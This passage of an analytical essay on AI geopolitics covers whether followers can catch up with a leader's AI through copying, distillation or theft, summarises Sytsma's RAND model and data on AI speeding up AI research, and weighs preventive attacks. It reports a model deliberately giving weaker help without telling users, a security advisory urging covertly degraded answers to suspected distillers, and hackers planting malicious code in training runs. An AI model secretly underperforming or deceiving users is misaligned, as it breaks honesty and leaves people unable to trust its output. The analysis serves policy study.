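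Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake in the original post and withdrew its main argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The post had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 90 more secret ideas than its rival. A rival that gains 30 ideas a year needs three years to reach the leader's present level, but one that gains 300 a year needs less than four months. Faster general progress therefore shortens the lead in time, unless the leader's stock of secret ideas grows just as fast.

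The review compares two projects that keep everything secret to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, so the distance between them grows only a little and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. Keeping a three-year lead would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

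Whether a follower can keep up therefore depends mainly on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secret work. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a multi-year acceleration would probably gain a decisive advantage. The 90% figure was only an illustration, and it probably fits the leading American companies less well now that they publish so little.

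Other projects could respond by pooling their research and shutting the leader out. Kokotajlo doubted this would be easy, because so much AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. A large coalition would also have more trouble keeping secrets than a single company would.

### Can the follower use the leader's newest model?

Parker Whitfill thinks self-improving AI could help a follower overtake the leader, whereas some people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expect it to lock in the American lead. Whitfill argues that the more of the research a model can do, the more a follower gains by obtaining it. In his example, OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A follower that gets hold of GPT-8 could use it to train GPT-9 and pull ahead without having paid to develop any of the earlier models.

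Whitfill doubts that OpenAI could stop GPT-8 from helping its competitors, either legally or technically. But the company could use GPT-8 internally and sell something weaker. It could also sell narrow tools, or limit how much outsiders use the model, since AI research may take many requests. None of these measures would help if a rival stole the weights.

The two arguments therefore make opposite assumptions about access and secrecy:

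| | For the leader to pull away | For the follower to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| **Methods** | The leader keeps a large share of its discoveries secret | Discoveries leak, or others soon make them too |
| **Newest model** | It stays inside the company or will not help with AI research | The follower can buy or steal it while it is still new |
| **Money** | The leader can wait years before selling its best models | The leader has to sell them to pay for the next ones |
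| **Compute** | The leader has at least as much as the follower | The follower has enough to train the next model |

Even a short delay before release matters more as progress accelerates. Suppose the leader keeps each model to itself for three months. If a new generation takes a year, the follower gets each model when the leader is a quarter of the way to the next. If AI cuts that time to two months, the leader has finished GPT-9 and is halfway to GPT-10 when it releases GPT-8. The follower can then finish GPT-9 two months later, which is three months after the leader did. Whitfill's follower would overtake the leader only if the leader paused, or if the follower got the model at once and built the next one faster.

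On 9 June 2026 Anthropic tried the kind of ban that Whitfill had doubted. It released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page document on the model's abilities and safeguards. Willison (2026) quotes its disclosure that the model would deliberately give weaker help with developing leading language models, for example with designing AI chips or building the systems that train a model across many chips. Users would not be told. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of its traffic. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but it wanted to avoid speeding up "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

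Anthropic apologised and changed the policy within about a day, after AI researchers protested (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). It ended only the secrecy, and the service now openly passes such requests to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model (Fortune, 2026). Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast.ai, had objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere, which would increase the imbalance of power. Kokotajlo's argument requires this kind of imbalance.

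The restriction is unlikely to stop a determined follower. Chinese developers were still sending Claude millions of requests through fraudulent accounts in July, and they could divide a large project into tasks that look like ordinary programming. Anthropic warned that its filters would block some legitimate work, so a stricter ban would drive away customers.

A government can cut off access more bluntly. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that in the same month, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to end all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Access returned on 1 July, but the order showed foreign developers how quickly they could lose it.

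### Sytsma's model of a self-reinforcing lead

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, works out when an early lead in AGI would fade and when it would grow without limit. The model has a leader and a follower, each of which can be a country or a bloc. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. The equation for the gap in quality is

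rate of change of Δx = φ + λx·Δx + β·Δz

Here Δx is the gap in quality on a logarithmic scale, so doubling Δx turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one. φ is the leader's initial head start, which fades after three months to two years. Δz is the gap in how much AI the two sides have at work, and β measures how much a developer learns from putting its AI to work.

The most important term is λx, the rate at which the gap grows or shrinks on its own. If λx is negative, copying and imitation close the gap. At −0.14, for example, it halves in five years. If λx is positive, the gap widens because better AI helps the leader build better AI. λx is different from the catch-up rate λ in the earlier worked example.

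Sytsma estimates how large λx could be if only the leader had automated its AI research:

λx ≈ θ·s·(m − 1)·1.4

The 1.4 is the current yearly growth rate of AI software progress on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to a doubling every six months. Automation multiplies this rate by m, for which Sytsma takes a range of three to six from work by Eth and Davidson at the research organisation Forethought. The variable s is the share of software progress that matters for the quality of AI, and θ is the share of the leader's speed-up that remains after copying.

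With s = 0.5 and m = 4, a θ of 0.25 gives a λx of about 0.53, and the gap doubles in 16 months. A θ of 0.05 gives about 0.1, and the gap takes nearly seven years to double. θ can be pictured as the share of the leader's speed-up that the follower misses. If the leader's research becomes four times as fast, the follower's becomes 3.25 times as fast when θ is 0.25 and 3.85 times as fast when θ is 0.05. Small differences in how well copying works therefore have a large effect on how fast the gap grows.

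Sytsma gives little evidence for setting θ at 0.25. The formula also cannot produce a negative λx, so it cannot describe a follower that catches up. It converts a difference in growth rates into a feedback effect, and this conversion is exact only when Δx is 1, which means the leader's AI is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. For a smaller gap, the formula understates how fast the lead would grow at first.

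The gap can also grow when λx is negative. If better AI leads to wider use and wider use leads to better AI, the two effects together can outweigh copying. Without a shortage of hardware, this happens when

βρ > λx·λz

where ρ is the effect of better AI on its use and λz is the equivalent of λx for the gap in use. In one of Sytsma's examples λx and λz are both −0.2, so each gap would shrink quickly by itself, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The left-hand side is 0.81 and the right-hand side only 0.04, so the lead grows. A leader can also reinvest its higher income in hardware, which lets it use more AI and learn more from it. A follower that copies every model might still fall behind in either of these ways.

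### What the simulations found

Since nobody knows most of these values, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, each run covering 20 years. In about 20% of runs, the two sides converged. In roughly another 28%, the gap grew slowly, and the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years. In the remaining half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

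Of those 100-fold gaps, 96% came from runs with a positive λx, in which AI progress reinforced itself. These runs took about ten years on average to reach that gap. The other 4% took longer, and nearly all of them depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware.

The length of the head start had little effect on whether the two sides converged. When investment could respond quickly, cutting the head start from 24 months to three lowered the share of runs with a 100-fold gap from 62% to 46%, but about a fifth of runs converged either way. For copying, this suggests that a follower that narrows the gap once may only postpone the problem. To solve it, the follower has to keep copying fast enough to make λx negative.

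Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains, which slows the leader's research and use of AI. The milder "ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows the share of 100-fold gaps that each policy prevented.

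| Policy | Self-reinforcing AI progress | No self-reinforcing AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The figures for self-reinforcing progress are low partly because the policies are mild. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so a λx of 0.5 becomes 0.44 and the gap still reinforces itself. An attack that destroyed most of the leader's data centres would have a much larger effect. The figures in the last column also come from only about 80 runs.

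These percentages depend on Sytsma's modelling choices, so none of them is a forecast. Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the draws were positive, and in this model any positive λx eventually makes the gap grow. If the upper limit had been 0.1, the value given by θ = 0.05, only a quarter of the draws would have been positive and far more runs would have converged. The 96% includes every 100-fold gap with a positive λx, even if hardware or wider use also contributed.

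The model leaves out some ways for the follower to recover. For example, it keeps λx constant, whereas a real follower might try harder to copy as it fell further behind. Sytsma accepts that the gap might then grow very large but not endlessly. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely and that nobody loses control of it. The simulations are useful mainly for showing how much the outcome depends on the sign of λx. By a rough calculation, nearly 80% of the runs with a positive λx ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of those with a negative λx.

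### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The leading companies published detailed evidence on this in 2026, although most of it measures activity rather than progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly exaggerates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

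In March Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because software developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

AI has improved fastest at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. These figures depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they do not mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast.

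Claude agents also did well on the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

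The evidence on judgement is more mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. But when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic also built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of safety research proposals, and estimates that human researchers would pick the preferred proposal 77% of the time. Fable 5 did so 60% of the time at best, and guessing would give 50%.

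OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of their own. In September OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, partly because compute limits it.

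Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows why large gains on some tasks may produce a modest gain overall. If AI makes a fraction f of the work a times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the total speed-up is

m = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/a]

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, research becomes 3.6 times as fast, which is within Sytsma's range. If AI can speed up only half the work, because the other half is waiting for experiments to run, research becomes only 1.8 times as fast. In that case, with θ at 0.25, λx is about 0.14 and the gap takes about five years to double. Anthropic's staff already struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, which is one such limit on the speedup.

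Outside researchers are divided. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports doubts about Anthropic's claims, and Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a sudden take-off. The companies also have a commercial interest in appearing close to a breakthrough. But they publish some figures that weaken their case, and two competitors describe much the same pattern. AI has likely made research at the leading companies noticeably faster, though probably by less than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

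Outsiders get access to a leader's models later than its own staff do. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February, but the general public could not use a model of that class until Fable 5 came out on 9 June, three and a half months later. If such a model doubled the speed of research, the leader would do seven months' work at the old pace in that time, while a follower without the model would do three and a half. Once the follower had the model too, it could do the missing three and a half months' work in under two months, but by then the leader might have a better model.

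### Acting before copying stops working

A follower that can copy today may expect to lose that ability. The leader might stop selling its best models, improve its security or move too fast. The worked example can show how this deadline affects the motive to attack. Suppose the follower now has a one-in-three chance of catching up each quarter, and the leader cannot make its lead permanent while copying works. Once copying stops, the chance of catching up falls to 2% a quarter, and h, the chance that the lead becomes permanent, rises from zero to 5%.

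| How long copying will keep working | Largest loss from war at which an attack now is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Indefinitely | 1.7% of the stake |
| Two years | 2.8% |
| One year | 7.7% |
| Six months | 16% |
| It has already stopped | 34% |

A deadline two years away makes little difference, because the follower will probably have caught up by then. But a six-month deadline raises the threshold more than ninefold, even though copying still works as well as before. The current speed of catch-up is therefore a poor guide to how safe a lagging state feels.

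These thresholds assume that the state must attack now or never. If an attack would work just as well later, the state should keep copying and attack only if it hasn't caught up by the deadline. It has reason to attack early if it expects the leader's AI to make an attack harder, perhaps by strengthening the leader's cyber defences. Sytsma's results also support acting early, which usually helped the follower more than acting forcefully later. When AI progress reinforced itself, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if the follower acted early enough, compared with 11.5% if it acted at a fivefold gap.

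The deadline that gives a state reason to attack early also gives it reason to steal weights before the leader secures them, stockpile chips and collect as many outputs from the leader's models as it can. These steps can reduce the motive to attack if they give the state a strong enough model to continue the research by itself. But if the leader discovers a spying operation, the deadline could come sooner, which would increase the motive to attack.

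The lagging state also has to guess when the deadline will come. OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated researcher is one possible date, but companies miss targets, and an automated researcher would not necessarily make the lead impossible to close. The state could also misread signs that it is losing access. A government that took the June 2026 order as the end of foreign access to the best American models would have been proved wrong within three weeks.

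Sytsma warns that a follower that waits for proof may wait too long, but says this is not advice to intervene. A government that acts on weak evidence might attack to stop a lead that would have faded anyway, as the lead did in about a fifth of the simulations.

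## Does cheap copying prevent war, or give the leader a reason to attack?

If copying will soon erase the leader's advantage, that is reassuring for the lagging state, but the leader loses whatever its rival regains. A leader that expects to lose a lot may therefore have its own reason to attack while it is still ahead.

### How faster copying moves the motive to attack

In the earlier worked example, the leader gets 80% of what is in dispute while it is ahead and 50% once the lagging state catches up. Suppose the leader could go to war at its present odds and settle the contest permanently. The table shows the largest loss from war, as a percentage of what is in dispute, at which each state would still attack. The lagging state's figures are for an attack just before the leader pulls ahead, and the leader's are for an attack afterwards.

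| Speed of catch-up | Chance per quarter that the lead becomes permanent | Lagging state | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0% | 1.7% | 28% |
| Slow | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| Fast | 5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Slow | 5% | 34% | Would not attack |

In every row the two thresholds add up to 30% of the stake, which is the size of the shift in power. In this example, faster copying therefore moves the motive to attack from the lagging state to the leader rather than removing it. In the last row the leader's threshold is minus 4%, meaning it does better by waiting even if war costs nothing, because its lead is more likely to become permanent than to disappear.

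The figures overstate the leader's motive because they are based on the assumption that one attack could stop its rival from ever catching up. A missile can destroy a data centre, but the rival's engineers would keep their knowledge, and a stolen model fits on a portable drive. The leader would have to destroy its rival's chips, and the rival would try to replace them. If an attack delayed a fast follower by only a year, the leader should accept losses of at most 2.2% of the stake, compared with 28% if the attack stopped the follower permanently. If the leader also had a 5% chance each quarter of making its lead permanent, the figure for a year's delay would rise to 9%. A leader has the most to gain from delaying its rival when it needs only a little longer to make its lead permanent.

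### The RAND study of preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios in which pressure to attack might lead to war if progress towards AGI continued. They judge that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but they think a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

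The study's framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the final version:

- what kind of shift in power the state expects
- how well different kinds of preventive action would work
- how much they would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable, either because they will fight or because the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger

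An attack is most likely if national leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever builds it first. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that teaching governments how powerful AI might become could therefore make them more likely to attack.

For the leader, cheap copying makes the expected shift in power larger, but it makes an attack less effective, because the rival can copy everything again. It may also make conflict look more inevitable, if the leader takes theft as a sign of hostility. The RAND study finds that the risk of war is lower when AI spreads slowly through a country's economy and armed forces, because rivals have time to respond. This doesn't show that slow copying between countries would also lower the risk.

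There are good reasons to expect a monopolist to be more dangerous than a rival without the technology. Bas and Coe argue that states are usually too unsure about the next technology to fight over it, since most new technologies have modest effects. Once one side has it, both can see what it does. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical, which makes them less likely to start a war over it. A government that already had AGI would not doubt that it was real or powerful, and might also expect its AI to help it win.

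*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND exercises on how the US government might respond to AGI, participants who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. That response would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

The working paper by Burdette and Demelash is dated 2 May 2025, and RAND had published the final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, by early October. The main findings are the same, but the final version compares preventive "attacks" where the working paper compared preventive "war". This matters because a cyberattack or a single strike on a data centre might not start a war. Both versions conclude only that war is unlikely, so neither offers much reassurance about limited attacks.

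The finding about monopolies also assumes that the monopoly lasts long enough for the leader to defend it. If China reached AGI four to eight months after the United States, which is how far its models lag now, the American government would have only that long to recognise what its companies had built, decide to attack and prepare. A cyberattack might be possible in that time, but a major war would be hard to organise. Very fast copying therefore strengthens the leader's motive to attack but leaves it less time to do so.

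The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that the American think tank CNAS suggested such strikes to stop China from reaching AGI first, and that the idea was widely criticised as reckless. However, the executive summary of CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends only the scenario exercise mentioned earlier. Such a strike would aim to prevent a Chinese monopoly, which is the less likely motive in the RAND study. A state that leads today can also have this motive if it fears that its rival will overtake it.

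### Why the United States did not attack before 1949

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, and its government knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build its own bomb. In June 1946 President Truman wrote a private note about stockpiling atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. Senior officials seriously considered a preventive attack. Bas and Coe review the two usual explanations for why the United States never attacked and offer their own.

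Several historians think that war would have been too difficult and dangerous. The United States had sent most of its forces home, and the Soviet army could have retaliated in Europe. The Americans had too few bombs and aircraft to hit the many Soviet targets, and knew too little about the Soviet nuclear programme to destroy it with a small strike. George Quester and Scott Silverstone object that the United States could have fixed much of this in 1946, because it greatly strengthened its forces within two years after the Soviet test and the start of the Korean War. They argue that moral objections were decisive, because an unprovoked attack would probably have killed millions of civilians, and officials did not think the public would support it.

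Bas and Coe add that American officials thought they had plenty of time. Intelligence agencies expected a Soviet bomb by 1953, with a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952, and some influential analysts expected it much later. The Americans knew little about the Soviet programme and did not realise how many secrets Soviet spies had taken, and some believed that the United States controlled the supply of uranium. A government that thought it had years to spare could put off both the war and the expense of preparing for it. This would explain why many officials called for a huge military build-up only after the Soviet test.

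Bas and Coe accept that their model cannot show which explanation is right. The historian Michael Gordin puts most weight on America's lack of military preparation but agrees that the long estimates discouraged an attack. The explanations are also compatible. If officials believed the danger was years away, they had less reason to build the forces that would have made a war practical, or to question their moral objections to war.

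Soviet copying was safest when the United States underestimated it. According to Quester, the Soviet Union delayed its test until it had enough material for more bombs, because it knew it would be vulnerable between revealing the first one and having an arsenal. A state that steals a powerful AI model would have a similar reason to keep the theft secret until it had put the model to use. Chinese companies, by contrast, publish their models, so American researchers can measure the gap between Chinese and American models every few months, and an American government would find it hard to convince itself that China was years behind.

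China has nuclear weapons, whereas the Soviet Union did not until 1949. If the United States would not fight a rival without them to preserve a monopoly, it is even less likely to fight one that has them. The Soviet case supports the RAND study's judgement that war is unlikely, but it is only one case.

In the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand, by contrast, northern Maori tribes bought muskets from European ships and attacked southern tribes that had none. Bas and Coe argue that the northern tribes acted partly because they expected the others to get muskets soon. The wars lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. Muskets let the attackers fight from a distance, and potatoes, also introduced by Europeans, could feed them on long expeditions. Some of the attackers also wanted to enslave their enemies, so prevention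 was probably not the only motive. The contrast with 1949 suggests that a leader is most likely to defend a temporary advantage when attacking carries little risk. Among nuclear powers, this is truer of cyberattacks than of war.

### Closing the routes in 2026

A leader that fears copying can try to prevent it without attacking. The United States moved towards this in 2026, though not consistently. In June a panel of government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. The administration held off on adding them to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In July senior officials warned that Chinese AI companies could face investigations, sanctions and trade restrictions. By mid-October the government had put no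 company on the list for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

Much of the action was technical. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI asked American developers to subtly change their answers, without telling the user, when a request was very likely part of a distillation campaign. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, calls this the advisory's most striking recommendation. In October Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which some had done to extract Claude's reasoning, according to Zhou. The November chip rule then restricted Chinese companies' access to overseas data centres. The News International reports that DeepSeek and Zhipu AI are now having trouble finishing their next flagship models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* says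 the government and American companies are closing off methods that Chinese developers had long relied on.

Secretly giving bad answers is itself a mild form of sabotage. A follower that trained on them would be further behind than it thought, so its government might stay calm until it discovered the deception. That might happen quickly, since the NSA, CISA and FBI say the companies already test answers for such countermeasures.

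On 27 July China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" (AsiaOne, *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*, 2026) and promised "all necessary measures" to protect China's interests (Global Times, *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms*, 2026). On 9 September the ministry warned of unspecified "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for acting against Chinese companies, Xinhua reported. Economic retaliation seems much more likely than sabotage, at least at this stage, because the warning came from a trade ministry and the same statement offered talks on AI, which the two countries' presidents had already agreed to hold.

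### Is it safer to close the routes or leave them open?

In the worked example, closing the routes for copying and theft moves the lagging state from fast catch-up to slow. If the lead has a 5% chance per quarter of becoming permanent, this raises the largest loss the lagging state would accept from attacking from 7.7% to 34% of the stake, while the leader no longer has a reason to attack. Whether this makes war less likely overall depends on which state would lose less by fighting and which is more willing to take the risk.

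How fast the leader cuts off the follower's access also matters. Bas and Coe advise powerful states that arm others to change the quantity or quality of those weapons slowly, and to conceal coming changes, because a sudden change can prompt an attack. They also warn that a state that expects its supplier to cut it off soon may fight while it is still strong. The same reasoning applies to the United States, which has supplied China's AI developers with chips and model outputs, often against its will. But a slow or announced closure gives the follower time to stockpile chips and outputs.

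If the leader leaves the routes open, it has less time to be careful. A leader whose rival could catch up in three months can stop for at most three months to fix a safety problem if it wants to stay ahead. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race to AGI could become a race to the bottom on safety. They even expect that success in controlling early systems might make governments and companies complacent. Closing the routes would not solve this by itself, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete with one another. A larger lead over China gives them more time to be careful only if they agree to use it that way or their government tells them to.

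Copying also spreads dangerous abilities to people outside the rivalry between states. Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its safeguards, and Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry that widely available AI systems with the skills of hackers and virologists would make attacks easier for rogue actors. Both governments have reason to prevent this. Root (2026) writes in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND game-theory paper, that shared risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation on limiting the spread of AI.

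A leader that tolerated theft to keep the peace would also show other states that they can gain from stealing, and its companies would have less reason to spend billions on research that a rival could take for much less. Anthropic's case for closing the routes is mainly strategic. It argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but too little compute, and have stayed close by exploiting gaps in export controls and distilling American models. If Anthropic is right, closing the routes would widen the American lead considerably, which is the policy's purpose but might also frighten China.

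Some people who prefer mutual sabotage threats to an unrestrained American race might therefore want the leader's security to stay imperfect. One option Delaney lists for them is not to pursue SL5, the level of security intended to stop the strongest states. Rivals could then see more of what American developers were doing and launch more effective cyberattacks, so they would be less likely to resort to missiles. Delaney presents this as an implication of preferring sabotage threats and does not endorse it. The same list includes building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

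The proposal has some logic, because SL4 should still stop criminals and most routine operations by major cyber powers, so that only a state that made the theft a top priority could succeed. But the leader could not choose which state that was or control what it did with the weights. A weakness that is tolerable today could also let someone steal a far more dangerous model next year. If the purpose is to let rivals see what the leader is doing, agreed inspections would be less risky. Delaney also recommends research on verification, whichever side of the argument one takes.

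A safer approach is to make an attack less useful without trying to stop all copying. The final RAND study, as Clark quotes it, suggests dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, together with the means to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy is not meant to win the race or to slow progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Protecting data centres from missiles does not prevent distillation, so a leader could do it without making its rival fall further behind. Better cybersecurity, however, protects against theft as well as sabotage, so it could widen the gap.

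### How much reassurance does a temporary lead require?

A leader that closes the routes to copying could try to reassure its rival in other ways, such as the promise of restraint that Patell and Guest study. Since the rival is unsure how large the threat is, the promise only has to make the threat seem small enough that war is not worth the risk.

A rival that thinks the American lead is temporary needs even less reassurance. Patell and Guest identify two problems with promises of restraint, and a short lead eases both. The first is that the penalties for breaking a promise may seem small compared with the gains from dominance. Suppose the leader could gain g each quarter by exploiting its lead. With the discount factor from the worked example, the total is worth 50g if the lead lasts forever, but only about 2.9g if the rival has a one-in-three chance of catching up each quarter. The penalty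 could therefore be about a seventeenth as large and still deter the leader.

The other problem is that governments and voters change their minds. A one-year promise depends mostly on people already in office, but if the lead is permanent, every later government has to keep the promise too.

Copying can prevent war only if the leader cannot do irreversible damage while it is ahead. If the leader could destroy its rival's government in three months, the rival would take little comfort from knowing that the lead would end in nine. The rival has to believe that the lead will be both short and too small to use.

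Each time the leader closes off a way to copy or steal its AI, its lead looks more lasting, so it has to do more to reassure its rival. Delaney mentions one possible measure, giving the leader's AI a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments and a duty to block attempts to build a replacement without that rule. The leader might not want to limit itself so much, and its rival would need some way to check that the AI really had the rule.

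### Does spying replace an attack or prepare one?

Spies could help with that check, and they could also steal the model. But hackers who can copy a model may also be able to damage it. Delaney suggests that China might insert malicious code into American training runs, or claim to have done so. If the United States could no longer trust its models with sensitive military work, it would find it harder to turn them into a decisive advantage. The claim alone might be enough to undermine that trust, and it would be more believable if China could show that it had been inside the network.

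A state that has this access must weigh continued theft against sabotage, which would probably expose its hackers. Suppose theft is worth v each quarter and the leader has a chance d of discovering the hackers in each one. Stealing for as long as possible is worth

v / [1 − δ(1 − d)]

With δ at 0.98 and a 5% chance of discovery, sabotage would have to be worth more than about 14 times v, or over three years of theft. With a 50% chance of discovery, it would have to be worth only about two quarters of theft. A leader that improves its security may therefore make the hackers already inside its networks more dangerous for a time. It would do better to remove them all at once than to let them notice that it was gradually finding them.

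If the leader finds foreign hackers in a company's training systems, it may not be able to tell whether they came to copy the model or to corrupt it. In ordinary times it would probably expel them, complain and perhaps impose sanctions, since states are used to cyber espionage. During a crisis over Taiwan, it might take the same discovery as the start of an attack. The leader might also fail to detect the hackers. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state whose systems an enemy has secretly penetrated could enter a confrontation without knowing how weak it is, so both sides might go to war expecting to win.

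Spying is a substitute for an attack while it is working, but it can become preparation for one when the spies expect to lose their access or the two states are already close to war.

### States that cannot catch up by copying

The ability to copy AI reassures a state only if it can use what it copies. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. In the worked example, a state has no chance of catching up and faces a 5% chance each quarter that the leader's advantage becomes permanent. That state should be willing to lose up to 44% of the stake to prevent this. China's threshold would be 7.7% if it really were a fast follower.

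Russia does have some alternatives. It can download Chinese open-weight models, and China might sell it more advanced technology. Its nuclear weapons should also protect it from conquest, if Fearon is right that they will still deter attacks after AGI. A state with neither nuclear weapons nor a serious AI industry may fear the leader just as much, but has little chance of attacking successfully. Russia is unusual in combining a weak AI industry with the means to do serious damage. If the United States left the copying routes open to keep China calm, Russia could face two countries with much more powerful AI than its own.
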